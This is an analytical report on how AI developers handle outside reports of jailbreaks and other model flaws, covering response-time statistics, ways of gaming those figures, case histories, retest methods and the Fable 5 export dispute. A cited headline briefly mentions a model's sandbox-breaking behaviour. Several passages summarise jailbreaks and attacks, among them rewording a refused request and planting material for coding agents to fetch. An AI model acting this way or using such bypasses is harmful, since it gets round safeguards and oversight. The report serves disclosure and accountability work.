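Companies have good reasons to automate some of this work. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* explains that its analysts spend most of their time on reports they will close as informative or not applicable. Elastic now filters reports first with HackerOne's AI and then with its own agent, which agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 reports whose outcomes were already known. That is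 good enough to help with sorting, but the agent disagreed with the engineers on about 115 reports, and Elastic leaves the final decision to a person. A developer that uses such tools should publish its time to substantive response and the share of reports it closed without human review.

### Ten reports over 90 days

An average over closed reports leaves out the slowest cases, because a report that is still open has no closing time. Suppose an outsider follows ten reports to one developer for 90 days. Four close, on days 5, 12, 20 and 40. The outsider loses track of two on day 30, when their reporters stop answering emails. The other four are still open on day 90.

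The median for the four closed reports is 16 days, halfway between 12 and 20. The developer could truthfully advertise this figure, even though seven of the ten reports were still open on day 30.

Statisticians call the six reports without a closing date censored, because observation stopped before anyone saw them close. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses each case for as long as someone could observe it. The estimate starts at 1, because every report is open at first. It changes only on days when a report closes:

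new estimate = previous estimate × (1 − d/n)

Here n is the number of reports open and in view just before that day's closures, and d is the number that close.

| Day | Open and in view (n) | Closed (d) | Calculation | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 × 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 × 8/9 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 0.8 × 7/8 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 0.7 × 4/5 | 0.56 |

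The two lost reports count as open until day 30 and then leave the calculation. Between day 20 and day 40, n falls from 8 to 5 because one report closed and these two dropped out. No reports close after day 40, so an estimated 56% are still open on day 90. The median is the time at which this estimate first drops to 50%, the definition used in *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages. Here the estimate stays above 50%, so the median is not reached, and the outsider can say only that it is longer than 90 days.

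The calculation assumes that the two lost reports were as likely to close later as the reports still being tracked, an assumption Clark and colleagues call "noninformative" censoring. It could easily be false here, because the reporters may have lost interest after the developer fixed their problems, or given up because nobody replied. If both reports closed on day 30, only 40% of the ten would be open on day 90, and the median would be 30 days. If both stayed open, the share would be 60%. Clark and colleagues note that losing a few cases usually causes little bias, but two out of ten is a lot, so the outsider should also publish the 40% to 60% range. Because ten reports is also a very small sample, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 56% estimate would run from about 23% to 89%.

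A developer can measure its own channel more easily because it holds all the tickets. It should not lose track of any, so it only has to allow for those still open. Software researchers already use the method this way. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies it to the time Linux kernel vulnerabilities take to get fixed, and treats those still unfixed when the study ended as censored.

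A median over fixed cases is not enough, because it doesn't show what share of reports were fixed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a vulnerability. Among the vulnerabilities that vendors did fix, the yearly median wait stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. The paper also compared several other programmes, where the share of reports fixed ranged from 5% to 94%. Google's bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, had the highest share, with 82 of 87. The lowest was for reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers of third-party software, who had fixed 165 of 3,216 by November 2026. These shares are not a fair ranking of maintainers, because the programmes' reports differ in severity and validity, and some of Anthropic's may have been too recent to fix.

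### Fixed and rejected reports

The 56% estimate counts all closures together, whether the report was fixed or rejected. Suppose the developer rejected the reports that closed on days 5 and 12, and fixed those that closed on days 20 and 40. "Fixed" and "rejected" are then competing outcomes, because a rejected report normally won't lead to a fix.

The estimated share fixed is the sum, over each day with a fix, of the share of reports still open just before the fix multiplied by the fraction of those open reports fixed that day. Day 20 contributes 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.10 and day 40 contributes 0.7 × 1/5 = 0.14, so the developer fixed an estimated 24%. The same method gives 20% for rejections, and with the 56% still open, the shares add up to 100%. Statisticians call this measure cumulative incidence, which *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines as the probability that one outcome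 happens by a given time and before any competing outcome.

Running the Kaplan–Meier calculation for fixes alone, with rejected reports treated as lost from view, overstates the chance of a fix. It gives 1 − (7/8 × 4/5), or 30%, because rejected reports are treated as if they still had the same chance of a fix as open ones. According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, a paper on kidney patients, the equivalent result applies only to an ideal world in which the competing events don't exist. Here, that would be a world where the developer never rejects a report. The error grows with the number of rejections, so this method would make the developers that reject the most reports look better than they are.

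### Severity and slow cases

Developers should also split their results by severity. For example, a developer might receive 90 minor reports and 10 severe ones, then close every minor report on day 3 and none of the severe ones within 90 days. Its overall 90-day closure rate would be 90% and its median time to closure would be 3 days, but its closure rate for severe reports would be zero.

The acceptable time also depends on severity. HackerOne suggests that its more ambitious customers fix critical flaws within 90 days, high-severity flaws within 120 days and all others within 180 days.

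Within each severity level, percentiles are more useful than means. Suppose a developer answers 80 reports after one day and 20 after 60 days. The mean is 12.8 days, but no reporter waited 12.8 days. The median of one day and the 90th percentile of 60 days describe the typical wait and the long ones. Percentiles can also be estimated while some reports are still open. In the ten-report example, the mean can't be calculated yet, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is that a quarter of reports had closed by day 20.

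Percentiles do not help if the slowest reports are missing. In an early analysis of nearly 100,000 reports, HackerOne published the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of response times. It calculated them only for resolved reports, the same mistake that produced the 16-day median.

### Ways to game the figures

A developer can improve any of these measures without helping reporters or users. It usually takes a second measure to notice.

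| Measure | How to game it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledgement | Send automatic replies | Time to substantive response |
| Time to substantive response | Ask needless questions and pause the clock | Total wait, including pauses |
| Time to triage decision | Reject anything that is hard to reproduce | Share of rejections reversed on appeal |
| Time to mitigation | Block only the exact prompt in the report | Share reopened after a retest with variants |
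| Time to closure | Close hard reports as informative or duplicate | Outcomes by severity, and the status of the original report for each duplicate |
| Share answered | Send unwelcome reports to an address that keeps no records | Number of reports received at every address |
| Share closed, by outcome | Mark partial fixes as "fixed" | Independent retests of a sample |
| Share reopened | Ask for a new report when a fix fails | Share of new reports that concern an earlier fix |
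| Share escalated | Make appeals hard to find | Complaints made in public or to a coordinator |
| Any result split by severity | Downgrade slow reports | Share of reports downgraded after submission |

The "informative" label on HackerOne is especially easy to misuse. HackerOne's *Report States* defines it as valid information that requires no action, but adds that companies often use it to imply accepted risk. The same label can therefore cover a harmless observation and a dangerous flaw that the company has decided not to fix. A report also becomes informative automatically if the company asks for more information and the report stays in that state for more than 30 days. HackerOne's *The Journey to 100% Responsive Programs* announced that the platform had shut down inactive programmes and closed all their open reports as informative, including some that were only waiting for a fix. The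 reporters were not penalised. Developers should count accepted risks separately from reports that need no action.

The share of reports reopened is also unreliable on HackerOne, because the platform requires a new report when a fix fails or someone finds a way around it. The new report should refer to the old one, so a developer could count these references instead.

Escalations are easier to count. Bugcrowd's *Request a Response* describes a formal button for requesting an update or a new decision. Few escalations could mean that reporters are satisfied, or that they don't expect an appeal to work. The share of appeals that change the decision helps to distinguish between these explanations.

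### A minimum set of figures

A developer could publish the following every quarter for each reporting channel, split by severity. It should wait until every report from the quarter is at least 90 days old, so that recent reports don't distort the results.

- The number of reports received, including those out of scope, and the number closed without human review.
- The median and 90th percentile of the time to substantive response, with unanswered reports included as still waiting, and the share answered within 30 days.
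- The share of valid reports with a mitigation in place by day 30 and by day 90.
- The outcome of every report at day 90: fixed, rejected, out of scope, risk accepted, duplicate or still open. These should add up to 100%, and duplicates of an unfixed flaw should have their own line.
- The share of closed reports that reopened, including new reports about a failed fix. This figure needs another 90 days and can follow a quarter later.
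- The share escalated, and how many of those escalations changed the decision.
- The definition of each clock, including any pauses, and a note whenever a definition changes.

The share fixed is the closest equivalent to the completion rate in a product recall, which is the share of recalled products that the maker has dealt with. None of these figures would reveal a prompt or identify a reporter, although a developer with only two or three severe reports in a quarter might have to combine several quarters to prevent this. Much of the data already exists for reports made through a bounty platform. HackerOne, for example, gives its customers audit logs and a dashboard of mediation cases. For reports sent by email, like Mira's, the developer would have to record the dates itself.

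## What happened when outsiders reported problems?

Outsiders have few such figures for AI developers, so the main evidence on how companies treat reports comes from the people who sent them. These include individuals who felt ignored and academic teams that sent one finding to several companies and recorded the replies.

### A report to xAI's safety address

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received an automated response. When he and Gleave published their account in August 2026, they reported no other reply.

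Their article contains no statement from xAI, which may have fixed the jailbreak without telling anyone. But if xAI had sent a substantive response, it could disprove the story by releasing that response. By the previous section's measures, xAI's time to acknowledgement was short, and its time to substantive response is censored at ten months or more.

Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, is in a much stronger position, because many developers already use it as a tester and it has personal contacts at others. Even so, Gleave says that developers listen but dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on any given finding. He gives no dates and doesn't say which developers argued most, so nobody can check his account case by case. A dispute about severity may also be reasonable, since a developer may have other safeguards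 that a tester cannot see.

Both authors have had to contact staff personally to get a finding to the right team. People without such contacts may try every address they can find. In an account in the AI Incident Database, one reporter describes emailing OpenAI's privacy and support addresses and getting replies that pointed to an FAQ page. The reporter believed that AI had written the replies. The reporter also emailed Microsoft's security and abuse addresses but got no answer, and used a Microsoft web form but got the reply "case closed".

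### Shane Jones, Microsoft and OpenAI

In late 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, found a way past some of the safeguards in OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 while testing it independently. He was an outsider to OpenAI, but Microsoft used DALL·E 3 in its own image tool, Copilot Designer.

According to GeekWire, Jones told his managers about the problem on 1 December 2023, and they told him to file it in Microsoft's internal security system as well. A reviewer replied the same day that the team monitored Microsoft's network and user accounts for cyber threats, and that the problem didn't seem to affect either. The reviewer suggested sending feedback through OpenAI's website and added, "I am proceeding with case closure." A dashboard would count this as a reply and a closure within one day, even though the reviewer had decided only that the problem was someone else's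 responsibility.

On 9 December Jones submitted the details through OpenAI's website. He heard nothing, and on 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL·E 3. Five days is a very short wait for coordinated disclosure, although his letter did not explain the technique. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete the post. He deleted it, and says he asked repeatedly for the reason over the following month but never received one.

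On 30 January 2024, after fake explicit images of Taylor Swift had spread online, Jones wrote to two US senators, a congressman and Washington state's attorney general. Microsoft then told the press that it had investigated and that the techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products. It added that one of its senior product leaders had passed the feedback to OpenAI. OpenAI also told the press that it had investigated as soon as it received the report and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems.

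If the companies are right, there may have been nothing to fix, and the failure was that nobody explained this to Jones. By his account, he had waited 52 days since writing to OpenAI. Outsiders can't settle the technical dispute, because neither statement included test results. Microsoft's other point is weaker. It said it had recommended its internal reporting channels so that it could test his concerns before he went public, but he had used one of them and could quote the reply.

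Jones kept testing, and his later reports were more about ordinary use of Copilot Designer than about ways around its safeguards. For example, a harmless request for a picture of a car accident could produce a sexualised image of a woman. In a letter to Microsoft's board on 6 March, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), Jones wrote that the channel for reporting such problems was an email address at the company's Office of Responsible AI, which reached five employees. People who wrote in received no tracking number, and Jones knew of no deadline for a response. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team.

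He had also met the managers responsible for the product and written an internal post on 14 February that drew more than 70,000 views. He asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool, or at least to add warnings and raise the age rating of its Android app. Microsoft already knew about some of these risks, since OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that harmless prompts could produce suggestive images, particularly of women. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether the remaining risk was acceptable in a product for all ages.

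Jones wrote to the board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, on the same day, and the press covered both letters. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), citing CNBC, reports that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts by 8 March. The tool also blocked requests for images of teenagers with assault rifles, a problem that Jones's internal post in February had described as reported but not fixed. It still produced violent car-crash scenes. Microsoft may have been working on these changes already, but they appeared more than three weeks after the internal post and two days after the news coverage.

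Referring Jones to OpenAI could not have solved all the problems he reported, because the two companies had put different safeguards around the same model and Microsoft had to fix its own. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the issues in Copilot Designer (Fortune, 2024).

*Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, describes what happened afterwards. Copilot Designer stayed on the market, and the FTC acknowledged Jones's letter. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had arranged for Jones to meet its responsible AI staff. OpenAI had sent no direct reply to his first report, but once he was well known, it met him and later thanked him publicly for reporting a different weakness.

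### One finding, several developers

A report to one company can't show whether another would have handled it better. For that, several companies need to receive the same finding.

*Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025) describes a universal jailbreak that worked on nearly every model the team tested. The researchers, from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, built it from a method that had been on Reddit for more than seven months, so developers could have found the weakness without a report. The team contacted several leading developers directly and through bounty programmes. Several companies did not respond, and others replied that such problems fell outside their bounties and suggested other channels.

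Ben-Gurion University's own article, *Proceed with Caution*, gives a different account, in which one major company failed to respond and others dismissed the jailbreak as non-critical. The difference matters because a company can rule a report "out of scope" for its reporting channel without deciding that the danger is non-critical. The accounts may differ because some replies arrived between them. Neither account links a reply to a named company or gives a date, so the study is evidence of poor responses in general but can't be used to compare developers.

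Icaro Lab, an Italian research group, contacted every company involved before publishing a jailbreak study in November 2025. Only Anthropic had replied by the time Euronews (2025) covered the study on 1 December, saying it was reviewing the work. Meta declined to comment to The Guardian and the other companies did not answer the newspaper, but ignoring a journalist is different from ignoring the researchers who reported the problem. According to Particle News, a news summary site, Google DeepMind said it was updating its filters, so Google may have acted on the finding without replying to the researchers.

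The companies also had unequal reasons to reply. Particle News reports that the jailbreak succeeded in about 62% of trials across 25 models, ranging from 0% on one small OpenAI model to 100% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear from the coverage how much notice the companies had before publication. The count of one reply was therefore made early, and some of the other companies may have replied later.

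The coordinator CERT/CC keeps better records. According to its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), it notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. DeepSeek replied on 27 March that it considered the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and that it would keep improving its protections. CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from any of the other six companies.

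Probably fewer than six of the seven companies stayed silent, because CERT/CC wrote in the same notice that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. An earlier notice, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), also quotes a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson but records no statement from OpenAI, so a blank entry in these notices doesn't prove that a company stayed silent.

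The largest comparison of model providers concerns a privacy flaw. Someone watching encrypted internet traffic could often guess the subject of a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025, with help from Microsoft's security response centre (*Whisper Leak*, 2025). OpenAI and xAI had mitigated the flaw by the end of August, Mistral AI did so in September, and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to do so, for various reasons, and several never responded despite repeated follow-ups. The researchers published in November.

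The four named companies took a median of about two and a half months to fix the flaw. If no other company fixed it, 24 of the 28 still had no fix after five months, which is too many to calculate a median for the whole group. The researchers don't name the companies that refused or stayed silent, which is considerate but means that readers can identify only the good performers.

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study of AI agents that read and send email, shows even more clearly that acknowledging a problem does not mean fixing it. Of the 67 suppliers contacted, 22 formally acknowledged the risks, made up of all four makers of software frameworks but only 18 of the 63 makers of finished applications. The reports led to 16 entries in the public CVE catalogue. These flaws were still unfixed when the researchers published, so they withheld the catalogue numbers to avoid helping attackers. Many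 of these suppliers build on other companies' models, so their responses don't show how OpenAI or Google handle reports.

These comparisons don't produce a ranking. Anthropic answered Icaro Lab when others had not, but it has no statement in CERT/CC's notice and is not among the four companies that *Whisper Leak* credits with a fix. OpenAI was among the first to fix the flaw that *Whisper Leak* describes, but it had not answered Icaro Lab by 1 December.

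### Reports that led to a change

Some reporters got a fix after a poor start. Dave Kuszmar, who found the ChatGPT-4o jailbreak in CERT/CC's earlier notice, first contacted OpenAI directly. The company referred him to Bugcrowd, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*, which relies on reporting by BleepingComputer. CERT/CC then notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its notice on 30 January 2025, after the 45 days set by its standard policy. OpenAI had mitigated the jailbreak by then, but the notice doesn't give the date, so mitigation took between 0 and 45 days from CERT/CC's notification, and longer from Kuszmar's first contact.

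In *URGENT*, Adam Uzonyi (2026) describes how ChatGPT gave him what looked like another person's medical information during ordinary use. He reported it through OpenAI's bounty program on Bugcrowd, where a reviewer closed the report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. His second submission was marked as a duplicate. He filed another, and the reviewers later reopened the closed report because a wider internal review had confirmed a technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the problem, the report received the highest priority rating, and Uzonyi was paid $2,000.

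OpenAI did not confirm that the information was real or belonged to another user, although Uzonyi treats this as established in parts of his write-up. A chatbot can invent a convincing medical record, and neither the reporter nor an outside reviewer can tell from reading it whether it was invented or leaked. Repeating the prompt can't rule out a leak, because the leak may have depended on conditions that have passed. Uzonyi sensibly recommends that someone with access to the developer's logs check such reports before anyone closes them. His chronology doesn't date the stages, so readers can't tell from it how long the mistake lasted.

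Another pair of reports suggests that companies respond better to evidence of harm. In May 2026 a researcher named Green told several AI companies about a weakness in how their services handle models' hidden reasoning. By Green's account, the companies did not acknowledge any security implications. A second team then used the weakness to extract 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords, from data that people had shared publicly. After the team reported this, all the model providers acknowledged receipt and the attack stopped working, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026). The real passwords probably helped prompt this response, though Green's earlier warning may also have contributed.

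A reporter may also see a change and not know whether the report caused it. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a jailbreak report sent to a researcher at Anthropic, who assured the reporters that the responsible teams had received it. The reporters had recommended a particular change to the models' settings, and Claude Fable 5 was the first Anthropic model to enforce it. They "would like to believe" that their report played a role, and a short message from Anthropic could have settled the question.

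Security reports can fail as well. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reproduces two companies' replies to a team that found attackers could plant harmful material where AI coding agents were likely to fetch it. GitHub, which hosts code, replied on 4 February that nobody had bypassed any of its controls and that the problem was out of scope. That decision is defensible for a hosting service, but it leaves the repair to whoever builds the agents. Google's reply on 22 April was friendlier but contained no decision yet. It said the company had filed a bug and would tell the team whether it decided on a fix.

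In July 2026 Google also declined reports about AP2, its system for payments by AI agents, because of the software's tier in the company's open-source reward programme. Two smaller companies, CoralOS and Fetch.ai, both received reports on 6 July and had not answered when *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) appeared later that month. They were less than four weeks into a 90-day period, so it was too early to call them unresponsive.

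### The dates side by side

The table uses "not given" where the published account has no date or outcome. Many of these gaps are in the columns for decisions and fixes, which reporters can't observe directly.

| Case | Reported | Channel | First reply | Decision | Fix | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones to Microsoft, DALL·E 3 | 1 Dec 2023 | Internal security system | Same day | Closed, referred to OpenAI | Microsoft found no bypass | 14 Dec 2023, then 30 Jan 2024 |
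| Jones to OpenAI, DALL·E 3 | 9 Dec 2023 | Website | None before the first letter | No bypass, according to its press statement | None needed, according to OpenAI | 14 Dec 2023, then 30 Jan 2024 |
| Jones to Microsoft, Copilot Designer | By 14 Feb 2024 | Email, internal post, meetings | Not given | Product stayed available | Some prompts blocked by 8 Mar 2024 | 6 Mar 2024 |
| Kuszmar to OpenAI | 16 Dec 2024, after direct contact | CERT/CC | Earlier referral to Bugcrowd | Mitigate | By 30 Jan 2025 | 30 Jan 2025 |
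| Two jailbreaks, seven companies | 6 Mar to 8 Apr 2025 | CERT/CC | DeepSeek, 27 Mar | DeepSeek: a traditional jailbreak | Some services changed | 25 Apr 2025 |
| Fire and colleagues, several developers | Not given | Bounties and direct contact | Mixed, some none | Out of scope or non-critical | Not given | May 2025 |
| *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, 67 suppliers | Not given | Direct contact | 22 acknowledged | 16 CVE entries | None for those entries at publication | July 2025 |
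| *Whisper Leak*, 28 providers | June 2025 | Direct contact, with Microsoft's help | Not given | Mixed, some none | Four companies, Aug to Oct 2025 | Nov 2025 |
| Icaro Lab, all companies tested | Before publication | Direct contact | Anthropic only, by 1 Dec | Anthropic reviewing | Google said it was updating filters | Nov 2025 |
| Barton-Cooper to xAI | Oct 2025 | Safety email | Automated only | Not given | Not given | Aug 2026 |
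| *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, GitHub and Google | Not given | GitHub's bounty; Google's not given | 4 Feb and 22 Apr | GitHub: out of scope. Google: pending | Not given | July 2026 |
| *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, three companies | 6 July 2026 | Email; Google's reward programme | Google only | Google declined | Not given | July 2026 |
| Uzonyi to OpenAI | 2026, no exact date | Bugcrowd | "Not reproducible" | Reopened, rated critical | Yes, no date | 2026 |
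| *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, several providers | By Aug 2026 | Direct contact | All acknowledged | Not given | Attack stopped working | Aug 2026 |
| *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Anthropic | Not given | A researcher at Anthropic | Passed to the responsible teams | Not given | Setting enforced from 9 June 2026 | Sept 2026 |

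### How far can these accounts be trusted?

People who are unhappy with a company's response have more reason to write about it. Suppose developers handle 900 of 1,000 reports well and 100 badly, and that 1% of the people treated well and 20% of those treated badly publish accounts. The public would see nine good accounts and 20 bad ones, so about 69% of the published accounts would be negative even though 90% of the reports went well. The stories of Barton-Cooper and Jones therefore show that developers sometimes neglect reports and how this happens, but not how often.

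Academic papers are less affected by this bias. A team that finds a new attack will usually publish it however the developers respond, and can describe good responses as well as bad ones. But researchers still choose what to report to developers. *ADVERSA* (2026) covers successful jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that nobody reported to the companies before publication, because the general techniques were already well known. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer. The flaws that are reported to companies are probably newer and more technical than the problems most users meet, so an ordinary user might get a worse response than these teams did.

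Non-disclosure terms hide both good and bad handling of reports, and can also make a company's handling look better than it was. According to Uzonyi's write-up, OpenAI at one stage allowed him to say publicly only that he had "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award". That statement is true, but it leaves out the report's initial rejection.

The total number of reports is unknown too, so nobody can calculate a rate from these cases. The cases also don't show that AI developers handle reports worse than other software companies do. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who hunt for ordinary software bugs complained of slow responses, arguments over severity and too little feedback.

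Reports of problems that resemble conventional security flaws seem more likely to lead to a decision and a fix than reports about harmful answers. xAI fixed the *Whisper Leak* flaw within about two months of being notified in June 2025. That October, it sent Barton-Cooper only an automated response to a report about apparent help with a chemical weapon. Who was behind the reports may also have mattered, since Microsoft's security staff supported the first. But the replies to the Ben-Gurion team fit the same pattern, as do the written policies, which often exclude jailbreaks. Google defends its exclusion by arguing that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

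The difference usually holds, but there are clear exceptions. OpenAI mitigated Kuszmar's jailbreak, while Google declined the payment reports and several providers never responded to the report about *Whisper Leak*.

Outside support also seems to help. Kuszmar's report led to a recorded mitigation after CERT/CC took it up, and Microsoft changed Copilot Designer after Jones's complaints reached the press. This evidence is weaker because coordinators and journalists tend to choose the more serious cases, which a developer might have fixed anyway. A fairer test would be to send comparable reports to the same developer, some from an unknown individual and some through a coordinator.

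## How can anyone tell that a reported flaw has been fixed?

Most reporters in these cases learned of a fix because the developer announced it or because their own prompt stopped working. Neither is strong evidence when the flaw is in a model's behaviour. Engineers who fix a bug in ordinary code can usually point to the lines they changed and run a test that fails every time on the old version and passes on the new one. But an intermittent flaw like Mira's can seem to disappear even when nobody has changed anything.

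### Filters and later models

Developers often repair a flaw with a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. The classifier may miss variants of the reported prompt, as in Mira's case. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. A developer can therefore call a flaw fixed only relative to a stated set of tests. The proof is no reason to give up on repairs, because it doesn't establish how hard the remaining gaps are to find.

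Those test results can also go out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Its successor, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as strong as the old ones, and neither change shows that an old flaw came back. However, a retest from July can't show whether a repair still worked in November.

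The public knew about these changes, but developers can also adjust a filter without telling anyone. Outsiders can watch for some changes. When Anthropic was about to suspend Fable 5 in June, Willison (2026) ran a script that kept calling the model and recorded the minute it stopped answering. If the developer's terms allowed it, a similar script could send a saved set of test prompts every day and log how many answers were harmful.

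### A retest, step by step

A developer and a reporter could test a repair together as follows.

1. Choose the test cases before anyone starts the repair. Record the exact prompts, the model version, the product, the settings and the rule for what counts as a failure. If the developer picks the cases afterwards, it can leave out the awkward ones.
2. Write variants, and keep some of them from the engineers. Engineers who have seen every variant can train a filter to recognise just those.
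3. Add harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, such as a question about the labelled maximum dose. A filter that blocks every question about painkillers would otherwise pass.
4. Run each case many times on the unrepaired model, each time in a new conversation, and record how often the flaw appears.
5. After the repair, run the same cases again, then the variants and the harmless requests, in every product that uses the model.
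6. Repeat the whole set on each later model, and whenever the filter changes.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a flaw appeared in 20 of 40 runs before a repair and in none of 40 afterwards. If the true rate were still 50%, the chance of 40 clean runs would be about one in a trillion, so something has clearly improved. But the flaw may not be gone. If it still appears with probability p, the chance of 40 clean runs is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 40 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

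(1 − p)^40 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

If the true failure rate were above about 7%, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The table gives the corresponding bound for other numbers of runs.

| Clean runs, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Chance of a failure in the next ten tries, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99% |
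| 40 | 7.2% | 53% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1% |

A tester therefore needs about 299 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1%. The tester should choose that number in advance, because someone who starts again after every failure will eventually get 299 clean runs in a row, even from a model that fails more than 1% of the time. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support the same claim.

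The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester sets the model to choose its most likely next word every time, the model will give nearly the same answer 299 times, which amounts to a single test. If a tester tries 30 wordings ten times each and gets 300 clean answers, that is good evidence about those 30 wordings, but the sample for judging untried wordings is only 30. Even if the tester drew those 30 at random from a larger set, nearly 10% of that set could still reliably trigger the flaw.

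The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm and on how often people will try. If 10,000 people asked a question like Mira's, a 1% failure rate would mean about 100 dangerous answers. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Small samples also make it hard to judge a new report. OpenAI requires attacks that hijack an agent to be reproducible at least 50% of the time, but it doesn't set a number of runs. A reporter whose attack succeeds in 20 of 40 runs meets the requirement exactly, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 66%. If an attack works 60% of the time and an analyst tries it five times, there is about a one in three chance that the analyst will see fewer than three successes and could reject a valid report.

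OpenAI didn't state in its announcement whether the 50% threshold applies to reports of a failed fix. If a repair cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, a new report that the attack still works might no longer qualify.

### Five outcomes that developers may call "closed"

A report can end in any of five ways, and each should leave different evidence.

| Outcome | What happens to the flaw | Evidence the developer should keep |
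|---|---|---|
| Root cause removed | The model no longer produces the behaviour, even without filters | Model version, description of the change, retest with the filters switched off |
| Filter added | The model can still produce the behaviour, but a filter blocks the request or the answer | Filter version and start date, products covered, results for unseen variants, share of harmless requests blocked |
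| Account banned | One user loses access, and everyone else can still trigger the flaw | Date and reason for the ban, a search for other users doing the same, a separate open ticket for the flaw |
| Risk accepted | Nothing changes | Who decided, the severity rating, the reason, a date for review |
| Report rejected | Nothing changes | The reason, the prompts and number of runs tried, the model version, how to appeal |

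The first two outcomes look the same from outside, because the reporter sees only that the model has stopped giving the dangerous answer. Telling them apart requires running the test again with the filters off, which only the developer or a tester with special access can do. The difference matters when the developer later relaxes the filters or offers the model through a product without them.

A ban is a reasonable response to someone who misuses a model, but it doesn't fix the flaw. It also depends on usage records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. If Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, an analyst who opens a report 40 days after it arrived can't check who else was using the technique on the day it arrived.

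Accepting a risk or rejecting a report can be the right decision, but both depend on how severe the developer judges the flaw to be, and the reporter may disagree.

### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one report was, and Anthropic had to withdraw a model it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The report came from researchers at Amazon. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed it at Anthropic's request, describes their tests in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the firm she founded. The researchers gave Fable 5 and two other Anthropic models some open-source code with known vulnerabilities and some new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused one request to examine the code but accepted a differently worded one, and the researchers turned the output into test scripts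 through a process with several manual steps. Anthropic says that in one case the model also produced code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called government officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without giving details. The export control directive followed at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

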